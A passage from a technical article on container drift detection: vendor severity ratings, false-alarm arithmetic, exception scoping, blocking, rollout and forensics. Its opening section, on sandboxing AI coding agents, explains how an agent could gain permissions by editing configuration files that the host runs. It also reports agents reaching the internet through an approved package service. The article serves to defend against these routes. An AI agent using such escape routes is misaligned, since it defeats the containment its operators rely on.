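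The remaining limit protects the agent's configuration files, even those inside the workspace. Some of them contain commands that the controlling program runs at certain moments, often outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit such a file can therefore run code with more permissions than it has itself. A strict list of executables for the controlling program doesn't prevent this if the command uses a shell already on the machine, so the configuration needs protection too. NVIDIA would let only the user edit these files, by hand.

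NVIDIA enforces these limits in the operating system because a check in the agent's software can't control another program once it has started. It considers blocks on particular commands redundant if the limits work, though possibly useful as a second line of defence. It recommends virtual machines, keeping passwords away from the agent and regularly clearing out sandboxes. A fresh sandbox for each session also stops programs from old sessions accumulating in the baseline.

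The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it is to limit an agent's network access. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could reach a package service, Artifactory, that did. Every approved destination is therefore part of the boundary. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the environment, required virtual machines for high-risk code and added separate network controls outside the sandbox. It is also adding sensors on the host machines to detect unusual activity and attempts to gain more privileges.

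Podala Narasimha's design lets the agent reach only a gateway, the model and the service that looks up network names. The sandbox for generated code normally has no outside connections. The design is untested, and Podala Narasimha points out that the connection to the model always stays open and could carry sensitive data to the model's provider.

It also includes a kernel rule that would work better in a coding sandbox than alerting on every new program. The sandbox contains no Kubernetes credentials, so no program in it needs to open the directory where they would normally be. The rule kills any process that tries to. It would not fire on any of the 60 test programs in the Go session, and it also applies to Python scripts. But the example sandbox runs on gVisor, so the operator would have to confirm that the sensor receives these events.

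## How often is the alarm false, and when should execution be blocked?

Makers of drift detection tools have to rate the severity of an unexpected executable without knowing whether it runs in a web server's container or an agent's workspace. Their ratings differ widely. Google Cloud rates it low severity, Microsoft raises a high-severity alert if it matches a drift policy, and Falco's default rule gives it critical priority.

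Google's reason is that the customer may be changing its containers. Falco's maintainers point out that attackers very often drop and run a new program after gaining access. According to Microsoft's *Detect container runtime threats and misconfigurations*, the code in production should be the code that passed security review, so a new program means something changed after the image was scanned.

These reasons are compatible. Many attacks may involve a new program even though very few new programs come from attacks.

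The default settings differ too. Microsoft's default rule ignores drift, so most customers get the high-severity alert only if they enable it. A separate preset rule covers the namespace that holds Kubernetes' own components. Google's detector is also off by default. Falco's rule is on by default, and its maintainers expect operators to adjust it.

### What share of the alerts is real?

These numbers are invented. Suppose an organisation runs 2,000 containers, and 1% of them run a harmless new program each day, causing 20 false alerts a day. An intruder breaks into one container every 50 days, and the check catches 80% of intrusions. For the second column, suppose also that well-chosen exceptions cut the false alerts to 0.2 a day without hiding any intrusions.

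| Over 50 days | No exceptions | With exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless alerts | 20 × 50 = 1,000 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
| Real alerts, on average | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.8 / 1,000.8 ≈ 0.08% | 0.8 / 10.8 ≈ 7% |
| Work at 10 minutes per alert | 167 hours | 1.8 hours |

Even without exceptions, an alert is fairly strong evidence of an intrusion by the measure used for AI agents above, because a container is 80 times as likely to produce one on the day of an intrusion as on an ordinary day (80% against 1%). But 2,000 containers over 50 days make 100,000 container-days, and only one of them has an intrusion, so harmless alerts outnumber real ones by 1,250 to 1.

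In practice, exceptions usually hide some attacks. If they also cut the detection rate from 80% to 40%, about 4% of the remaining alerts are real, which is still roughly 50 times the original share. But the organisation now misses 60% of intrusions instead of 20%. An operator who judges exceptions only by how much they reduce the number of alerts will not notice the additional missed intrusions.

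### What causes false alarms?

Microsoft's example of a false alarm is a developer temporarily copying a diagnostic tool into a running container. Falco's maintainers also name debugging by administrators as a common cause. Other causes have recognisable patterns, and many can be fixed without an exception.

| Cause | What the alerts have in common | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | A terminal, an engineer's account and usually one container | Provide the tools in a separate debugging container with its own image |
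| Package update in a running container | A package manager among the parent processes | Build a new image and replace the container |
| Software that updates itself | The same new program in many containers at about the same time | Turn off the updater and take new versions through the image |
| Program unpacked at start | The same program a few seconds after every container start | Unpack it while building the image |

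Fixing the cause of a false alarm is better than adding an exception because it keeps the check just as strict, but it can take longer, particularly if a supplier controls the image. Grouping alerts saves work. If a self-updating program causes 15 of the day's 20 alerts, one person can make a single decision about all 15, provided the alerts contain enough detail to show that the same program caused them.

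### What have researchers measured?

The documentation for the Google, Microsoft, Falco and Sysdig checks gives no false-alarm rates, so operators have to measure the rate in their own containers. The closest published evidence is about whole servers, where updates are a major problem.

*A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) describes how automatically installed security patches cause false alarms. The patches change files on the server, and the monitoring system reports these legitimate changes as integrity violations. The paper proposes a package repository, TSR, whose digital signatures let a monitoring system verify the updated files. It claims that this eliminates the risk of false positives, but that can hold only for changes that arrive through the repository. A monitor would still report a diagnostic tool that an engineer copied by hand.

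*SLEUTH* (2018), which presents a system for reconstructing attacks from audit logs, tested for false alarms on four Ubuntu servers over three to five days. The servers received four security updates, and one server also had an upgrade that changed 110 packages. These updates and the upgrade changed several thousand program and script files in total. SLEUTH treats code from the network as untrusted, so each changed file could have triggered an alarm when it ran.

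One rule handled all of these updates. It trusts Ubuntu's package installer, dpkg, only when the standard update tools start it, because those tools verify the downloaded packages first. An intruder who started dpkg directly would not get the exemption. The rule still depends on the package source being trustworthy.

Operators can also prepare the allowlist before the update. Keylime, an attestation system that compares IMA's measurement log with an allowlist, has a tool that can build the list from a remote package repository and combine it with other sources, although this can take a long time. A list built from a whole repository also allows programs the machine has never installed, so it is looser than a list of the machine's own files.

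Containers avoid many of these false alarms if the organisation updates them only by replacing the image. Otherwise, they are likely to have the same problem as servers, because one routine upgrade inside a running container can put many legitimate programs in the writable layer.

### What does each exception allow?

An exception should cover one known activity, but the available settings often cover more.

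| Exception by | What else it allows |
|---|---|
| Image | Any new program in any container from that image |
| Process name | Any program with the same name |
| Path | Any program that somebody later puts at that path |
| Process that starts the program | Anything else that the process starts |
| Hash | Only identical copies, but the exception needs renewing with every version |

Microsoft's rules combine several of these. The example in its documentation allows a process called dev1.exe in Azure containers whose image names start with "Test123" or "env123". This is much narrower than exempting those images completely, but it still relies on names, and conditions such as "starts with" and "contains" can match images that somebody creates years later.

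The order of Microsoft's rules matters because the sensor applies only the first rule that matches. Suppose one rule ignores drift in every test cluster, and another raises alerts for a payment service. If the payment service runs in a test cluster and the test-cluster rule comes first, the service produces no alerts.

In Sysdig's policy, an exception always overrides a prohibition, regardless of the order of the rules. If an administrator prohibits a network tool by its full path and a colleague later exempts the whole directory to keep an updater working, the tool can run again.

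Sysdig also lets an operator exempt a process so that it can run new files without an alert. If an operator exempts Node.js because some packages start compiled helpers, the exemption could also cover Bun in the Shai-Hulud attack, since a Node.js script started Bun. Sysdig advises using these exemptions sparingly. If there are too many false positives, it recommends narrowing the policy's scope, but containers outside the scope then have no drift check.

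Each exception should therefore have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. Otherwise, perhaps nobody will know five years later whether the exception is safe to remove.

### Should the sensor report, kill or refuse?

If the sensor reports a program but doesn't block it, a false alarm takes only a few minutes of someone's time. But an intruder's program keeps running until a person acts on the alert.

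Killing the program is faster, but the program has already started by then. Sysdig kills programs on Linux kernels older than 5.0. On newer kernels, it can stop them from starting, which it prefers because they never run. Sysdig's sensor chooses the method when it starts, and it still kills programs on some systems, such as Bottlerocket, a Linux distribution for running containers. An operator who turns on "Prevent" should check which method each machine uses.

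If the response to a violation is delayed even briefly, an attacker can have enough time to steal a password. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) measured how quickly Keylime could respond to a policy violation on a rented server. Keylime detected the violation in under a second, and the other servers had cut their encrypted connections to the affected machine after about three seconds. A person could not respond nearly that fast, but a program can send a small file in much less time. A false alarm in that system would disconnect a whole server rather than stop one program.

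Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on what a mistake costs. Let C be the cost of blocking a harmless program, and let L be the loss that blocking prevents in a real attack compared with sending an alert. If p is the share of alerts that are real, blocking saves money on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

With the invented numbers above, blocking is worthwhile if L is more than 1,250 times C without exceptions, or more than 12.5 times C with them. If a wrongful block costs $200, the loss prevented has to be more than $250,000 without exceptions, or $2,500 with them. Reducing false alarms can therefore matter more to this decision than detecting a few more attacks.

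C also varies widely. Blocking a diagnostic tool delays one engineer, but blocking a program that the application unpacks at startup can stop the service completely. Restarting the container won't help, because the new container unpacks and tries to run the same program.

Sysdig can also kill the whole container immediately, stop it with ten seconds for an orderly shutdown, or pause all its processes. Killing or stopping a container makes sense if others can take over its work. If the container runs a self-updating program, though, the orchestrator could keep starting containers that the sensor then kills. A separate setting on the agent overrides these actions, which is useful in an emergency but can leave a machine only reporting executions that its policy is set to prevent.

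Microsoft's *What's new in Defender for Cloud features* lists drift blocking as a preview from 22 February 2026, with no general release by 18 June. Microsoft had already announced the general release of drift detection in October 2024. According to Microsoft's support matrix, blocking needs a sensor installed with Helm, a tool for managing software on Kubernetes, so some customers who already use detection may have to reinstall the sensor.

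A useful middle course is to block programs that match known malware and only raise alerts about other new ones. This interrupts much less legitimate work than blocking every new program, but it won't block legitimate tools that an attacker brings in, such as Bun or TruffleHog. Microsoft released a preview of malware blocking on the same day as drift blocking and made it generally available on 30 April.

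### Restrictions that need no list

An operator can also configure the container to stop new programs from running, without needing a list of programs or having to judge whether a particular one is malicious.

With a read-only root file system, processes can't write to the container's main file tree, so they can't add or replace programs there. Microsoft added a preview check for this setting in individual containers to its cloud security service on 1 June 2026. The check examines the configuration, so an organisation can find containers that lack the setting without running a sensor in the cluster.

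Most applications still need to write temporary files, so the operator usually attaches a writable volume. If programs can run from that volume, a read-only root may weaken detection. A download that would have landed in the writable layer, where the layer-origin test could report it, now lands on a volume the test doesn't cover. The operator should mount such volumes with `noexec`.

These settings also cause a kind of false alarm when they break legitimate applications. A program that writes its log beside its own files fails on a read-only root filesystem. A Java package that unpacks a compiled library into a temporary directory can't load it if the directory is on a `noexec` volume. Developers usually discover such failures during testing, which is better than an exception that might hide an attack for years. But not every orchestrator lets the operator set `noexec` on every type of volume.

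Minimal images leave out the shell, package manager and download program, which deprives an intruder of approved tools. This also removes one source of false alarms, because engineers can't casually install packages in the running container. However, it makes investigation harder. Google's instructions for examining a suspicious container include connecting to its shell, which isn't possible with a minimal image.

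These settings don't stop scripts run by the image's own interpreter or code placed directly in memory. They work best together with the check. In a container with a read-only root and `noexec` volumes, a new program should almost never start, so a report from one deserves a quick response. The report may also mean that somebody has changed the container's settings.

### Moving from alerts to blocking

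Microsoft's *Configure Binary Drift Policy* rates the effort of setting up drift detection as medium, mainly because the rules and alerts need adjusting. It rates the effect on users as low because only the security team handles the alerts. Blocking would affect users more, since a wrongly blocked program can interrupt a service.

A cautious rollout could work as follows:

1. Turn on alerts for all containers, including those that the maker's default settings ignore.
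2. Group the alerts by image and program, then fix the causes in the image where possible.
3. Add narrow exceptions for the rest.
4. Turn on blocking in a test environment and run every start-up, update and recovery procedure.
5. Turn on blocking in production for one fixed-purpose service at a time.

Before the last step, the operator needs to know how long a quiet period should be. Suppose harmless alerts from a service arrive independently at an average rate of r per day. The chance of getting none in 30 days is

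e^(−30r)

If harmless alerts occur independently at an average rate of r per day, the chance of seeing none in 30 days falls to 5% when r is about 0.1. A month without a harmless alert is therefore still compatible with one wrongful block every ten days, and 90 quiet days are compatible with one every 30 days. Real alerts are often not independent, because a monthly job or a yearly certificate renewal may start a program that nothing else uses. The quiet period should include as many of these events as possible.

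A quiet period can also mean that the sensor isn't working. Microsoft (2026) recommends testing drift prevention by deploying a container and deliberately causing drift in it. A harmless test program is enough. The operator should repeat the test after changes to the kernel or the container software, since either can affect the sensor.

The team also needs a quick way to undo a wrongful block. Microsoft's sensors can take up to 30 minutes to receive a new policy, so a service that can't tolerate that much downtime needs another fallback, such as returning to the previous image. Services that have a fixed purpose and raise no false alarms are the best candidates for blocking. Development containers and the workspaces of agents that compile code are usually better left in report-only mode, with other limits on what their programs can reach.

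### What to keep when an alert fires

Deleting the container also deletes its writable layer, which may hold the only copy of the program. Unless the program is doing immediate damage, the investigator should copy it out first. Pausing the container can help, because it stops the processes but keeps their memory and files.

Google recommends noting the program's full path and arguments, along with the names of the container, image, cluster and node. It also recommends collecting logs from the container, cluster and node, and looking for other findings from about the same time. Sysdig can record activity for a chosen number of seconds before and after an event, but the operator has to turn this on in advance.

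When somebody opens a shell through Kubernetes to debug a container, the cluster's audit log may show which account they used. Falco's maintainers suggest matching these log entries to Falco's alerts by namespace and pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together). They call the match "fuzzy", so the investigator should still ask the engineer whether the session was theirs.

Google also suggests looking up the program's hash on VirusTotal, a service that collects information about malicious files. A match with known malware is useful, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the program is safe.

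If the program came from an intruder, the team should replace the container and revoke any passwords or keys the program could have read. The team should also find out how the intruder got in, because a new container from the same image has the same flaws.
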